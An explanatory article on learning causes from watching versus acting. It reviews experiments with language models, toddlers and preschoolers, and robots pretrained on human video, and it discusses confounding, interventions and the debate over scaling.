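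Some of the four conditions matter more than others. The learner must be able to act later, because no recording contains the facts about a new system. The demonstrator doesn't have to be nearly optimal, since random trials and beginners' mistakes were both useful training data.

Confounding is less dangerous when the demonstrator is experimenting than when she is pursuing the goal. Suppose she chooses what to test because of a hunch that the recording doesn't reveal. A learner that copied her might test the wrong things, but its tests could still be valid, since its choices wouldn't depend on whatever gave her the hunch. If she relies on something she knew beforehand when she pursues the goal, however, a learner that copies her risks self-delusion.

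The experiments also simplified the world in ways the table leaves out. Lampinen and colleagues point out that their causal graphs were small and had no loops, and that the five-variable network had the right number of inputs and actions for its variables. A robot in a kitchen, given no list of things to vary, would have to discover for itself that the heat, the stirring and the thickness of the pan were worth testing.

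## What do language models add to the evidence?

In its first and longest round of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of documents that people wrote for their own purposes. It can't choose what the documents contain, so it is a passive learner during this round.

Text can describe interventions, their results and the reasons for them, including much that silent video leaves out. A film of the cook shows her stirring, but a letter from her might add that she stirred because she smelled burning, or that she once left half her pans alone to see what would happen. Text also contains explicit statements about what causes what, so when a model correctly says what stirring does, it is harder to tell whether the model inferred the effect or read about it.

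### Four worked examples

After their experiments with agents, Lampinen and colleagues gave a written version of the odd-one-out task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla dates from 2022 and is much weaker than current models, but it had learned only by predicting text, so it is a cleaner test of passive learning than most later models.

As before, the player has three practice trials to find out whether colour, shape or texture determines the reward. Each trial now describes three identical objects in words, such as three white striped squares, and the model changes one feature of one of them. In the final choice, one of three objects is rewarded, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

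Each prompt began with four complete games played by an expert. Only two of the three features mattered in these games, but Chinchilla then had to play a game in which the third mattered. The researchers repeated the test with each feature as the one left out. To build each prompt, they drew ten sets of four games, tried each set on 20 games with the familiar features, and kept the best set. They tested three prompts in each condition.

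Chinchilla generalised to the missing feature when the expert's games in its prompt included explanations of the results and step-by-step reasoning before the final choice. In its own game, it generated the explanations and reasoning. Without them in the prompt, it had some success with the familiar features but failed on the missing one. Either one alone helped, but the two together worked most reliably. With both, Chinchilla also did far better than chance when the final choice unexpectedly included a fourth object.

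The experiments were easy to copy. The three objects were identical, so only the choice of feature mattered, and the expert always tried colour, then shape, then texture. When the expert stopped experimenting as soon as it had found the right feature, Chinchilla did worse. It did far worse if texture was the missing feature, because those examples never showed anyone changing a texture. So the test is better evidence that Chinchilla could use experimental results than that it could decide which experiments to run.

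### Recitation or strategy?

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) proposes that language models answer causal questions correctly only when the answers appeared in their training text and repeating them reduced the prediction error. One of its examples is the finding that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head (a correlation of 0.79), presumably because wealth increases both.

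In a simplified version, three fair coins decide whether a country is rich, whether its people like chocolate and whether they are good at research. A country eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and likes chocolate, and it has many laureates if it is rich and good at research. Then:

P(many laureates | much chocolate) = 1/2

P(many laureates | do(much chocolate)) = 1/4

Records of chocolate consumption and Nobel laureates don't by themselves determine what share of countries would have many laureates if every country were made to eat a lot of chocolate. But an encyclopedia might state that wealth causes both the chocolate consumption and the laureates, and that chocolate has no effect on research. Someone who has read this can infer that the share would be the same as it is now. The causal hierarchy theorem still holds, because the reader got the necessary assumption from the text. Zečević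 and colleagues call this a loophole, and warn that a model will pick up false causal statements in the same way.

They also asked several models 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right, Luminous 50% and OPT 20%, though always answering yes would have scored 75%. Wording could also matter more than content. GPT-3 answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, but got it right when the prompt followed that claim with "is what most people say, but in reality".

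GPT-4 got all 20 right, although an earlier version of the study was public before GPT-4 was trained and may have been in its training data. It also answered all six questions about chains of imaginary things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. It could hardly have answered these by reciting facts from its training data. But each question stated which thing caused which, so GPT-4 only had to reason from the causes it was given, not discover them.

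Zečević and colleagues argue that a test of real understanding can't include worked examples, because a model may copy the reasoning in them. GPT-3's score on the chains rose from 45% to 100% with such examples. Chinchilla was also given worked examples, so its success doesn't count by this standard. That seems too strict, since the feature that mattered in the test didn't matter in any of Chinchilla's examples. But Chinchilla could have copied the reasoning and replaced "shape" with "texture", which requires much less than a general strategy for experimenting.

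A better test would use a system randomly generated after the model's training, with invented names and no worked examples. The system could also contradict common knowledge. For example, stirring could make sauces burn in a simulated kitchen where the model decides when to stir. A model that repeats what it has read will recommend stirring whatever the results, while one with a general strategy will compare stirred and unstirred sauces and recommend not stirring. A model with a general strategy should also use the results of earlier experiments to choose later ones.

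Some evidence suggests that language models repeat causal facts from their training data. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes research from 2024 in which models did much worse on causal questions about matters newer than that data. But a model that hasn't learned a new fact might still be able to discover it.

### When a new price implies a new shop

An expensive bottle of water is probably on sale somewhere like an airport, where thirsty people have little choice. A supermarket manager considering the same price needs to predict what would happen in her own shop.

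Gui and Toubia (2023) found in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that a language model can confuse these two situations. They asked GPT-4o-mini to play a customer looking at one of 40 grocery products. They gave each product 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price, and collected 50 answers at each price.

The researchers first had the model fill in details that the prompt left out. When they raised the product's price, the model also gave higher figures for what the customer had paid last time, what a competing product cost and how many days remained before the product expired. Today's price can't change what somebody paid last time, so the model was treating the price as a clue about the customer's circumstances, even though the researchers had set it themselves.

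They then asked whether the customer would buy the product, and put similar questions to 1,000 Americans, nine of whom they excluded. The people bought less as prices rose. The simulated customers bought more at first and less only at higher prices, even when the price of zero was left out.

Gui and Toubia blame the prompt, which can be read as a request for either P(purchase | price) or P(purchase | do(price)). These have different values, so no single answer can be right for both. A better model wouldn't remove the ambiguity, though it might guess correctly more often which one the researchers meant.

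Specifying confounders such as the customers' age and income helped, but didn't fully solve the problem. Stating the competing product's price made simulated customers give it too much weight. They bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than its competitor and never when it cost more. In another test, the researchers increased the number of customer characteristics they described from 14 to 30, and the errors shrank at first and then grew. Mentioning a confounder to a simulated customer can change what the customer buys, whereas adjusting for one in existing records doesn't change what anybody bought.

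Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model that the price was drawn at random from a given range and that the customer doesn't know this. It reduced errors in every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. They also trained GPT-4o-mini further on the survey and tested it on types of product they had left out. In one version, they added records of Amazon purchases, which don't show what people decided not to buy. The average errors in the predicted share of buyers, in percentage points, were:

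| Further training | Random pricing not mentioned | Random pricing mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| Survey | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Survey and Amazon purchases | 23.3 | 12.0 |

In the last two rows, the training and test prompts either both mentioned random pricing or both left it out. Mentioning it helped most when the training data mixed experimental and observational records, perhaps because the model could then tell them apart more easily. But an average error of 40 points is far too large for setting prices, and training on data from a real experiment reduced the error much more than changing the prompt did.

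The prompts also gave the model different roles. It was a customer in the prompt without random pricing and an expert predicting what a customer would do in the other. Some of the improvement may have come from the change of role. A third prompt, with the expert role but without random pricing, would show how much.

### Would more text cure the confusion?

This kind of mistake is central to a debate about scaling, which means training ever larger models on ever more data. Critics argue that scaling will leave models causally confused, because training on fixed records rewards any association that improves prediction, whether or not it is causal.

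More varied data may not help. In the original kitchen, 36% of stirred sauces burn. In the second, where only 10% of evenings are dangerous, a cook with the same habits burns 20% of the sauces she stirs. A model that trains on equal numbers of evenings from both, and can't tell the kitchens apart, will predict about 32%, which is wrong for both. Even if it could, it would learn only how often stirred sauces burn in each kitchen, and stirring would still look harmful. The critics expect such errors to matter most when a model starts to act, since its actions can break the associations it learned.

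Defenders of scaling reply that people write about causes as well as correlations, and a model has to learn about both to predict what they write. It can use the correlations to predict and the causal knowledge to decide. Adults also learn most of what they know about science from reading. The critics answer that people spend their childhoods dropping things and testing their parents' limits, and language models have no such experience. But those experiments mainly teach children basic physics, not how to separate the effects of three correlated variables, which took scholars centuries to work out.

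Some defenders also expect larger models to drop misleading associations on their own, because a causal account explains more of the data with fewer rules. The critics find this possible but speculative. A model might infer that a hidden variable may exist, such as the danger in the kitchen, but the critics doubt it could confirm this from fixed records alone.

The two sides disagree most about whether a model will use the causal knowledge it can recite. GPT-4o-mini could presumably have explained why correlation isn't causation, but it still inferred something about the shop from a price that the researchers had set. That supports the critics. The model's predictions improved when the prompt mentioned random pricing, which supports the defenders, unless the new role caused the improvement.

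The critics leave open whether further training through interaction would correct the confusion. Such training might instead teach the model only the associations that hold in the training environment.

### Finding a hidden rule

Several recent studies have let language models choose their own experiments. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) used a version of the blicket detector with four objects, some of which are "nexioms". The machine switches on either when any nexiom is on it (the OR rule) or only when all of them are (the AND rule). The learner chooses which combinations to test, then names the nexioms and the rule from 32 possible answers.

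The researchers tested 102 adults and six models. These are the numbers who got both the nexioms and the rule right:

| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
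| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues report that even strong models generally did worse than the best people on the AND rule, but they chose those people for their perfect scores, so the comparison means little. Each model's 24 games per rule also provide less information than games by 24 different people, because the model played six different puzzles four times each, with the randomness of its answers set as low as possible.

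The AND rule is harder because testing one object at a time never switches the machine on. If there are two nexioms, four tests are enough, because the learner can leave out each object in turn and the machine stays off only when the missing object is a nexiom. Adults who solved the AND puzzles took 11.2 tests on average and GPT-5 took 10.4, so neither was very efficient.

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* describes a 2025 experiment in which models reliably found OR rules but failed on AND rules, much as adults do. The models may have learned this bias from text that adults wrote, but the extra difficulty of AND rules could also explain the failures. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a model alternates between guessing and testing for 45 turns, and each guess must name both the objects and the rule. Researchers can then check whether each test could have disproved the latest guess,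 which could help show how the model goes wrong.

Samiei and colleagues also compared active and passive learning in people. Another 102 adults each watched the tests chosen by one member of the first group and saw the same results. Under the AND rule, 45% of them identified the nexioms, compared with 69% of those who had chosen the tests. Both groups had the same evidence, so the difference must lie in how people used it. A third group proposed their own tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12% succeeded. The researchers did not check whether language models show the same pattern, though in the study described earlier, GPT-4o also did worse with a record of experiments.

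### Why the base model matters

GPT-5's success is not evidence that passive learning is enough. Developers now usually follow next-word prediction with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the ones that earn rewards more likely. The model's answers then affect what it learns from, so it is no longer a passive learner. GPT-5 might have learned to experiment from text, from this later practice or from both.

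Researchers could give the same puzzles to a base model, which has learned only by predicting text, and to a version later trained with reinforcement learning. If both did well, passive learning would have been enough to solve them. If only the later version did well, the explanation would be less clear, because base models often fail to follow instructions. In Zečević and colleagues' tests, for example, OPT often repeated the question instead of answering it.

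Worked examples can show a base model how to answer, but they may also reveal the strategy. Researchers could avoid this by taking the examples from an unrelated task, such as a quiz with the same layout but no experiments. They would also need to know what text the base model was trained on. Recent collections of web text probably include answers by models trained with reinforcement learning, so a new base model might copy strategies for experimenting that another model learned by acting.

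## How do children learn causes by watching other people act?

Children watch people open doors, press buttons and whip egg whites for years before they can read about these actions. They also handle objects themselves, so psychologists who want to know what children learn from watching alone have to keep them from touching the equipment until the test.

A child might learn about causes from her own actions, from other people's actions, or from events that nobody caused. *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies* takes this distinction from Woodward. It illustrates learning from others with a young chimpanzee that watches her mother crack a nut with a stone and grasps that she could do the same.

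Causes may be hardest to learn from events that nobody brought about. The primatologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call imagined an ape that sees the wind shake a branch until the fruit falls. They thought it would astound most of their colleagues if the ape then shook the branch itself. Two-year-olds have a similar difficulty, though they learn readily by watching people.

### Choosing the object that works

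In *Learning About Causes From People* (Meltzoff, Waismeyer and Gopnik, 2012), 24-month-olds watched an adult do the same thing to two objects, only one of which produced an effect some distance away. The adult never described the events in causal terms, and the children didn't get to practise. When their turn came, the children used the object that worked. They also looked towards the place where the effect would appear before it happened, which a child who was only copying a movement would have no reason to do.

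When the effect came before the action, the children's choices fell to chance level. The youngest children were also more likely to treat one event as the cause of another when a person started the first event than when the same events happened by themselves.

Real buttons and door handles don't always work, so Waismeyer, Meltzoff and Gopnik (2015), in *Causal learning from probabilistic events in 24-month-olds*, made the effect unreliable. An adult put one of two wooden objects on a box, which always lit up and made a sound. Sometimes a machine 30 centimetres away then released a marble, which the children badly wanted. After watching, each child could put one of the objects on the box:

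| | Better object released a marble | Worse object released a marble | Children who chose the better object |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 4 times in 6 | 2 times in 6 | 23 of 32 (72%) |
| Second experiment | 4 times in 6 | 4 times in 12 | 22 of 32 (69%) |

If the children had guessed, about 16 in each group would have chosen the better object. In the second experiment both objects released four marbles, so the children weren't just counting successes. Waismeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the children might have been counting failures, because the worse object failed eight times and the better one twice. This could be tested with one object that succeeded 8 times in 12 and another that succeeded 2 times in 6, since both would fail four times.

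The children had some help from a warm-up with different objects, in which they put things on the box themselves and learned that doing so could release a marble. They then only had to work out which of the new objects to use, not what kind of action might matter. The adult also made eye contact and talked to them in the way people talk to babies, and the experiments don't show whether the children would have managed without these cues.

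It is harder to find out how early children begin to learn causes by watching others. Liu (2019) notes that infants between 6 and 12 months already attribute causal powers to people. But infants start picking things up at about 4 to 5 months, so they could have learned this from their own actions. Liu therefore studied infants too young to pick anything up.

### Predicting without acting

In *Just do it?* (2009), Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues tested Tomasello and Call's idea on children. Each child watched a block slide along a track by itself until it touched a second block, called the base. A wire ran from the base to a toy aeroplane, which then lit up and spun. After four repetitions, the block touched the base but the plane stayed off. Nearly all the children looked at the plane anyway, so they had learned to expect it to turn on.

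The experimenter then gave the child the block and asked, "Can you make the toy go?" If the child hadn't touched the block to the base within a minute, the experimenter moved it most of the way there and handed it back. The plane stayed off throughout the child's turn. The researchers counted a success if the child moved the block to the base and then looked at the plane, as if expecting it to start.

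The preschoolers, who were about four years old on average, usually succeeded. None of the toddlers did, though they were about two and had predicted the plane just as well. The researchers then changed what toddlers saw or heard:

| | Moved the block to the base without prompting | Then expected the plane to start |
|---|---|---|
| **Preschoolers**, block moves by itself | 10 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| **Toddlers**, block moves by itself | 0 of 16 | 0 of 14 |
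| Same, but the plane never fails | 1 of 15 | 1 of 14 |
| A hand appears to move the block | 12 of 18 | 13 of 16 |
| Block moves by itself, then once by hand | 8 of 18 | 9 of 16 |
| Plane is attached directly to the base | 10 of 18 | 11 of 16 |
| "The block can make it go", then "Can you make it go?" | 12 of 18 | 8 of 16 |
| "The block can make it go", then "Can you turn on the toy?" | 9 of 18 | 10 of 16 |
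| "See the block? Here it goes!" | 6 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

(The last column includes children who moved the block only after prompting, and leaves out those who never did.)

Three cues closed most of the gap: a person moving the block, contact between the base and the plane, and causal language. Talking about the block wasn't enough (last row). It encouraged some toddlers to move the block, but hardly any expected moving it to have any effect.

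The toddlers who saw the hand only once had seen the block start the plane when it moved by itself, but the plane failed to start when a person moved the block. More than half still expected their own attempt to work, perhaps because the hand gave the block's movement a purpose.

Bonawitz and colleagues warn that they ran the experiments separately at a science museum and didn't assign children to them at random, so the groups being compared may have differed in other ways. But such differences are unlikely to explain gaps as large as 0 of 14 versus 13 of 16, or 1 of 16 versus 10 of 16.

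*Giving the Giggles* (Muentener, Friel and Schulz, 2012) replicated the earlier finding that toddlers who predicted a physical outcome didn't go on to try to cause it. When the outcome was psychological, toddlers did try to cause it, so their failure with physical outcomes isn't a general inability to act on a prediction.

Muentener, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012), in *Mind the Gap*, tested whether toddlers' only difficulty was in starting an action. They hid the place where the block would meet the base and watched how toddlers reacted to the plane, so the toddlers didn't have to do anything. The toddlers' reactions depended on whether the block and base had touched, but only if a person might have set the block moving or the experimenter used causal language. Their difficulty therefore seems to lie partly in how they understand the events.

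It is less clear why causal language helps. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that hearing "make it go" used for both the block and the child may help a toddler connect what she predicts with what she can do. Alternatively, she may already be able to make that connection and take the adult's word that it applies here. In that case, the adult's sentence supplies a causal assumption that the events don't, as an encyclopedia can for a language model.

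### Were the toddlers wrong?

Someone behind the stage moved the block with a lever and started the plane with a hidden button. The apparatus was therefore a common-cause box, like the one described earlier, made to look like a copying box. Moving the block would not have started the plane, so the toddlers who didn't expect it to were right.

The toddlers' result can't be explained by their seeing through the trick, because nothing they saw could have told them which kind of box it was. When a hand seemed to move the block, most of them expected the block to work, even though the hidden person still controlled everything. The preschoolers did better because they treated the block as a possible cause and tried it, which anyone would have to do to find out whether it was the cause.

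Still, a block that moves by itself calls for more caution, because something unseen must be moving it and might also be running the plane. When a woman picks up a block because she feels like it, her decision is less likely to be related to the plane's other causes.

### Why a deliberate action is good evidence

Suppose a lamp comes on by itself in one minute out of ten. A woman presses a button four times, at widely separated moments that have nothing to do with the lamp, and each time the lamp comes on within a minute. If the button does nothing, the probability of this is (1/10)⁴, or one in ten thousand, so a child who concludes that the button works will almost certainly be right.

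The calculation holds only if the woman's timing is effectively random. If she presses the button whenever she hears a click that always comes just before the light, all four coincidences are guaranteed, even if the button isn't connected to anything.

Bonawitz and colleagues argue that children can reasonably assume that an event which consistently follows a person's deliberate action was caused by that action, because a string of coincidences is usually less likely. They also mention a researcher who, as a child, dropped a vase just before a citywide power cut and worried that she had caused it. Her assumption was reasonable but wrong, and she could have tested it by dropping another vase.

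Some evidence suggests that rats distinguish between seeing an event and causing it. In a 2006 experiment described by Bonawitz and colleagues, rats learned that a light went with both a tone and food. They then expected food when they heard the tone, but not when they had produced it themselves by pressing a lever. This is the right inference if the light causes both, because a tone the rat produced is no evidence that the light came on. Other researchers dispute this interpretation.

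Inventing an action after only watching seems to be harder for animals. As of 2009, Bonawitz and colleagues knew of no study in which an animal had invented an action after seeing only that one event predicted another. New Caledonian crows make complex tools, but Taylor, Cheke and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Of babies and birds* that skill with tools is not enough for this ability to evolve.

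### When should a child doubt what she sees?

A person's action is weaker evidence of what caused a result if something else would explain it. *Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events* tested whether toddlers take this into account. An experimenter touched both a button and a box with a light. For some toddlers, her touching the box could explain the flash, while for others the light seemed to come on by itself.

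When the toddlers were given the equipment, 13 of the 16 who had seen no explanation for the light went for the button first, compared with 6 of the 16 who had seen one. The experimenter had touched the button in both cases, so the toddlers weren't just copying her. They were more willing to believe that the button did something when they needed a cause for the light.

Children also need to know how often the outcome happens anyway. If seeds sprout 80% of the time whoever plants them, a gardener's high success rate isn't evidence of her skill. *Causal illusions in children when the outcome is frequent* reports that children as young as six mistake frequent success for evidence that an action works. They judged a planting contest between two characters and gave higher ratings when good outcomes were more common, although the characters' actions were unrelated to the outcome. Adults make the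 same mistake.

What the person knows also matters. *Learning about Causes from People and about People as Causes* discusses a child who watches an experimenter use blocks to start a machine. If the experimenter says she knows how the machine works, the child has reason to choose the same block she did. If that block then fails, the child may reasonably conclude that the experimenter doesn't know what she's doing. The child has to work out how the machine works and, at the same time, how far to trust the person operating it.

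When the person acting knows more than the child watching, that knowledge can help the child learn causes, but it can also mislead. If a cook stirs a sauce because she smells it burning, and the child doesn't know this, stirring seems to burn the sauce. The child should trust the cook's choice to stir, but not the comparison between stirred and unstirred sauces. If someone stirs at random, the comparison is sound, but the choice to stir is no guide to what works.

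The experiments with toddlers mostly leave out confounding. In the marble experiments, for example, the adult used each object on a fixed schedule, so her choices had no hidden reason. Two-year-olds can evidently learn from demonstrations like these, but the results don't show that they would notice confounding. A direct test could use an adult who picks up an object only when a faint hum indicates that a marble is coming, with only some of the children able to hear the hum. If children can allow for confounding, only those who heard it should doubt that the object makes the marble come.

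### Copying steps that do nothing

Children also make the opposite error and copy actions that have no effect. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box, using some steps that were useless. When the box was opaque, both the chimpanzees and the children tended to copy everything. When it was transparent and the useless steps visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees tended to leave them out, but the children kept copying them.

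Children can do more than mimic movements. Meltzoff (1995) let 18-month-olds watch an adult try to do something and fail. The children then did what the adult had been trying to do, although they had never seen it done. They did not do this when a mechanical device made the same movements. By that age, children already interpret a person's actions in terms of goals.

Derek Lyons and colleagues proposed in 2007 that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on an unfamiliar object as causally necessary. In their experiments, children often kept copying useless steps even after they had practiced spotting them and been told directly to leave them out. As with the toddlers and the plane, contact mattered. The children largely stopped copying a useless step if it involved a separate object that wasn't connected to the one with the prize.

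Another explanation is that copying is often sensible. Suppose a woman taps a box, turns a knob and pulls a handle, and the box opens. Assume for simplicity that either all three steps are necessary or pulling the handle is enough. Before watching, a child thinks there is a 20% chance that all three are necessary.

If the woman knows how the box works and wants to show the child, she will certainly include the tap and the turn if they are necessary. Suppose she would add them needlessly only one time in ten. Then, by Bayes' rule:

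P(all necessary | she does all three) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.71

If she is only guessing, she is just as likely to try this sequence whether or not all the steps matter, and the box opens either way. The child therefore learns nothing about the tap and the turn from watching her, and the probability stays at 0.2.

Copying might be worthwhile even then, because an extra tap takes only a second, and the child could lose the prize by skipping a necessary one. But if she sees someone open the box by pulling only the handle, she can drop the other steps, no matter who the demonstrator is.

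Daphna Buchsbaum and colleagues tested this account in 2011. Preschoolers watched an adult perform several sequences of actions on a toy, some of which made it play music. When the pattern of successes suggested that an early action was unnecessary, the children were more likely to leave it out. They also copied the whole sequence more often from an adult who presented herself as a teacher than from one who said she didn't know how the toy worked, though both performed the same actions.

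So children use both the statistics and what they know about the demonstrator. This account explains much of their copying, but it doesn't easily explain why some children kept copying after Lyons and colleagues told them not to. Those children may have had a strong habit of copying that usually serves them well, or they may have wanted to do things the adult's way as well as get the prize.

The same reasoning explains why a child can learn more from a lesson than from its events alone. Shafto, Goodman and Frank point out in *Learning from others* that people who learn from someone's actions can also draw conclusions from how that person chose them. If a teacher who knows about four buttons shows a child only one, the child may infer that the other three do nothing interesting. That inference would be a mistake if someone had produced the same effect by bumping into the button accidentally.

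### Watching compared with doing

A child who learns from other people's actions gets interventional data without acting herself. Simply comparing people who act with people who watch doesn't show whether she would learn more by acting, because the two groups may see different evidence.

Lagnado and Sloman (2002), in *Learning Causal Structure*, gave 33 students two tasks, one with observation and one with intervention. In one version, a rocket's temperature affected its pressure, and the pressure affected whether it launched. The observers saw 50 tests:

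| Temperature | Pressure | Launched | Didn't launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 16 | 4 |
| High | Low | 0 | 5 |
| Low | High | 0 | 0 |
| Low | Low | 0 | 25 |

After watching, the students strongly favoured a model in which temperature and pressure are independent of each other and both affect the launch. But temperature and pressure were not independent in the records, because the pressure was high in 20 of the 25 hot tests and in none of the cold ones. The students therefore saw enough evidence to reject the model, but most didn't use that evidence.

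Participants who could set the temperature or pressure themselves chose the correct model more often than observers did. It became the most common answer, though their answers overall still weren't clearly different from guessing. They could also see things the observers couldn't, such as whether a cold rocket launched at high pressure, and this better evidence may explain some of the improvement.

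Lagnado and Sloman (2004), in *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, found that people who intervened did better than people who only observed, even when differences in information were ruled out as the explanation. They attribute the advantage to timing. Someone who presses a button knows that whatever changes next is probably a result, while an observer who sees several events together has to work out which came first. But Greville and Buehner (2015), in *Temporal predictability enhances judgements of causality in elemental causal induction*, found that predictable timing strengthened causal judgements in both observation and intervention.

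Timing doesn't explain everything either. In another experiment, 34 students tried to work out how four coloured lights were wired together. Half chose which lights to switch on, and could cover a light to take it out of the circuit. Each of the others watched an animated scientist repeat all the tests that one of the first group had chosen, and saw the same results. The scientist moved slowly to each button before pressing it, so the watchers knew which light he was switching on.

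The students who chose the tests got a wiring completely right 54% of the time, compared with 29% for those who watched. Pressing the buttons was not what made the difference. In a second experiment, students who pressed the buttons themselves but had to follow instructions got 20% of the wirings right, while those who chose freely got 49%. (Lagnado and Sloman found no such difference in a similar comparison, but fewer than 20% of their participants succeeded either way, which left little room for one to show.)

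Deciding what to test therefore seems to help. Someone who covers the blue light and switches on the red one usually has a question that the result will answer, such as whether red affects yellow only through blue. Someone who watches the same test without that question in mind may not realise that the test is important. In the experiment with free choice and watching, people who chose more of the crucial tests generally did better, but people who watched more of them did not.

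If this is right, watchers should learn more when they can follow the experimenter's reasoning. A third experiment showed 24 students the same 40 tests in two orders. In the orderly version, the scientist first switched on each light by itself and then ran the tests that distinguished between the remaining possibilities. The other version put the tests in random order. The students only watched, but they got 85% of the wirings right with the orderly version and 60% with the random one. The orderly version may also have been easier to remember, though the students were allowed to take notes.

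The adults in the blicket-detector study by Samiei and colleagues, described earlier, also did better when they chose the tests than when they watched. Those who proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's did worst, so having a question in mind apparently helps only if people see the evidence needed to answer it.

Schoolchildren, too, learn causal structures more accurately from their own actions than from watching another learner produce the same data. Preschoolers give more weight to what they have done themselves than to what they have seen others do. This is partly sensible, since a child knows why she pressed a button but can only guess why somebody else did.

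## Does pretraining on human video improve robot manipulation?

Engineers want robots to learn from people because robot recordings are scarce. A toddler who watches an adult pick up a block has hands much like the adult's, but a robot that learns from the same scene may have two metal fingers, a camera at a different height and no sense of touch.

Recent experiments suggest that pretraining on human video helps robots handle objects, sometimes a great deal. But nearly all the results come from the teams that built the systems, and most of the footage differs in important ways from ordinary internet video.

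### What might carry over

A robot that has to stir a sauce could get several different things from video of people cooking:

| From human video | In the kitchen | Still needed from robot data |
|---|---|---|
| Visual features | A way of encoding images that separates the spoon from the pan | Which movements to make |
| Predictions of motion | How the sauce will look two seconds from now | Which of the robot's commands produce that change |
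| Hand trajectories | The path of the cook's wrist and fingers | How to follow the path with different joints, and how hard to grip |
| Latent actions | A code for "the spoon goes round" that fits people and robots | A translation of the code into commands |
| Plans | Pick up the spoon, then stir | The skill to carry out each step |

Many systems use more than one of these, so a higher success rate doesn't by itself show which one helped.

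### Visual features

Early work mostly used human video to learn visual features. In 2022 Suraj Nair and colleagues trained an image encoder called R3M on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video. Engineers could then freeze the encoder and train a control policy on its output with a few robot demonstrations. VIP (2022) and VC-1 (2023) took the same approach with different training objectives. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues note in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) that such encoders can't directly improve action prediction.

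It was also unclear whether the encoders needed human video. In 2023 Sudeep Dasari and colleagues compared pretraining datasets and found that ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, was a competitive choice. In their comparison, the kind of images in a dataset mattered more than the number of images.

But photographs don't show movement, and a newer comparison suggests encoders trained on video retain more information about actions. In *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well a small network could work out a simulated robot arm's actions from different encoders' features. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average action. They then trained each encoder further to identify the robot's actions. As a control, they repeated this training with the actions shuffled, so that each change in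 the picture was paired with the wrong action.

| Encoder | Original training | No further training | Correct actions | Shuffled actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Internet video | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| VideoMAE | Internet video | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Web-DINO | Web images | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The video encoders started well ahead of the image encoder and gained much more from training on the correct actions. Training on shuffled actions made all three encoders worse, so the improvement came from matching actions to their visible results, not just from extra training. The image encoder was weakest at recovering how the robot's hand rotated.

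The encoders also differ in design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of video. In another simulator, where the robot always works in one of four fixed settings, image encoders scored between 0.77 and 0.81 after further training. Yeom and colleagues suggest that a still image may contain more information about the action when the surroundings never change.

A better score doesn't guarantee that a robot will perform better either. Using learned features to help train a control policy raised success on one test with moved objects, but produced no clear gain across all the unfamiliar conditions. Most of these results came from a single training run.

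### Turning hands into action labels

Training a robot to copy human movements requires knowing what people's hands did. *EgoDex* (2025) describes a collection of first-person video made for this purpose, with the 3D position of the wearer's head, arms, wrists and every finger joint. Ego4D and ordinary internet video lack this data.

Kareer and colleagues, most of them at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, treated a person as one more kind of robot, using similar recordings. They started from π0.5, a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. People wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist, and repeated each task while keeping their hands in view. Software reconstructed the head's movement and the positions of 17 points on each hand.

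The researchers used the palm, middle finger and ring finger to define a position and direction comparable to those of a robot's gripper. They didn't estimate when the hand closed, because this is hard to judge while someone is holding an object, so the robot had to learn from robot data when to close its gripper. In the final round of training, half the recordings showed people doing the new task and half showed robots doing the most similar task available.

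*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a project led by NVIDIA, also used finger movements. Its main robot has 22-joint hands that can move much like human ones. Software converted 21 tracked points on each human hand into joint angles that the robot's hand could reach.

A head camera creates another problem, because a resting hand seems to move whenever the wearer looks around. The researchers corrected for the camera's movement and recorded how far the wrist had moved and turned since the start of each short action. These measurements can describe a robot's arm as well as a person's.

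Zheng and colleagues then ran a second round of training on a smaller set of closely matched human and robot recordings. People wore tracking gloves and cameras in the same arrangement as the robot's, and both the people and the robot performed 344 tabletop tasks. The set contained about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings.

Wrist cameras worn by people record close views of objects, which a robot with its own wrist cameras can use. In Kareer and colleagues' tests, human wrist cameras helped with two of four tasks. But none of these cameras shows how hard a person is pressing. GR00T 2, a newer NVIDIA system, doesn't process touch either. According to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots a hacer* (2026), its developers acknowledge that it sometimes misses subtle errors, such as a screw that is only halfway in.

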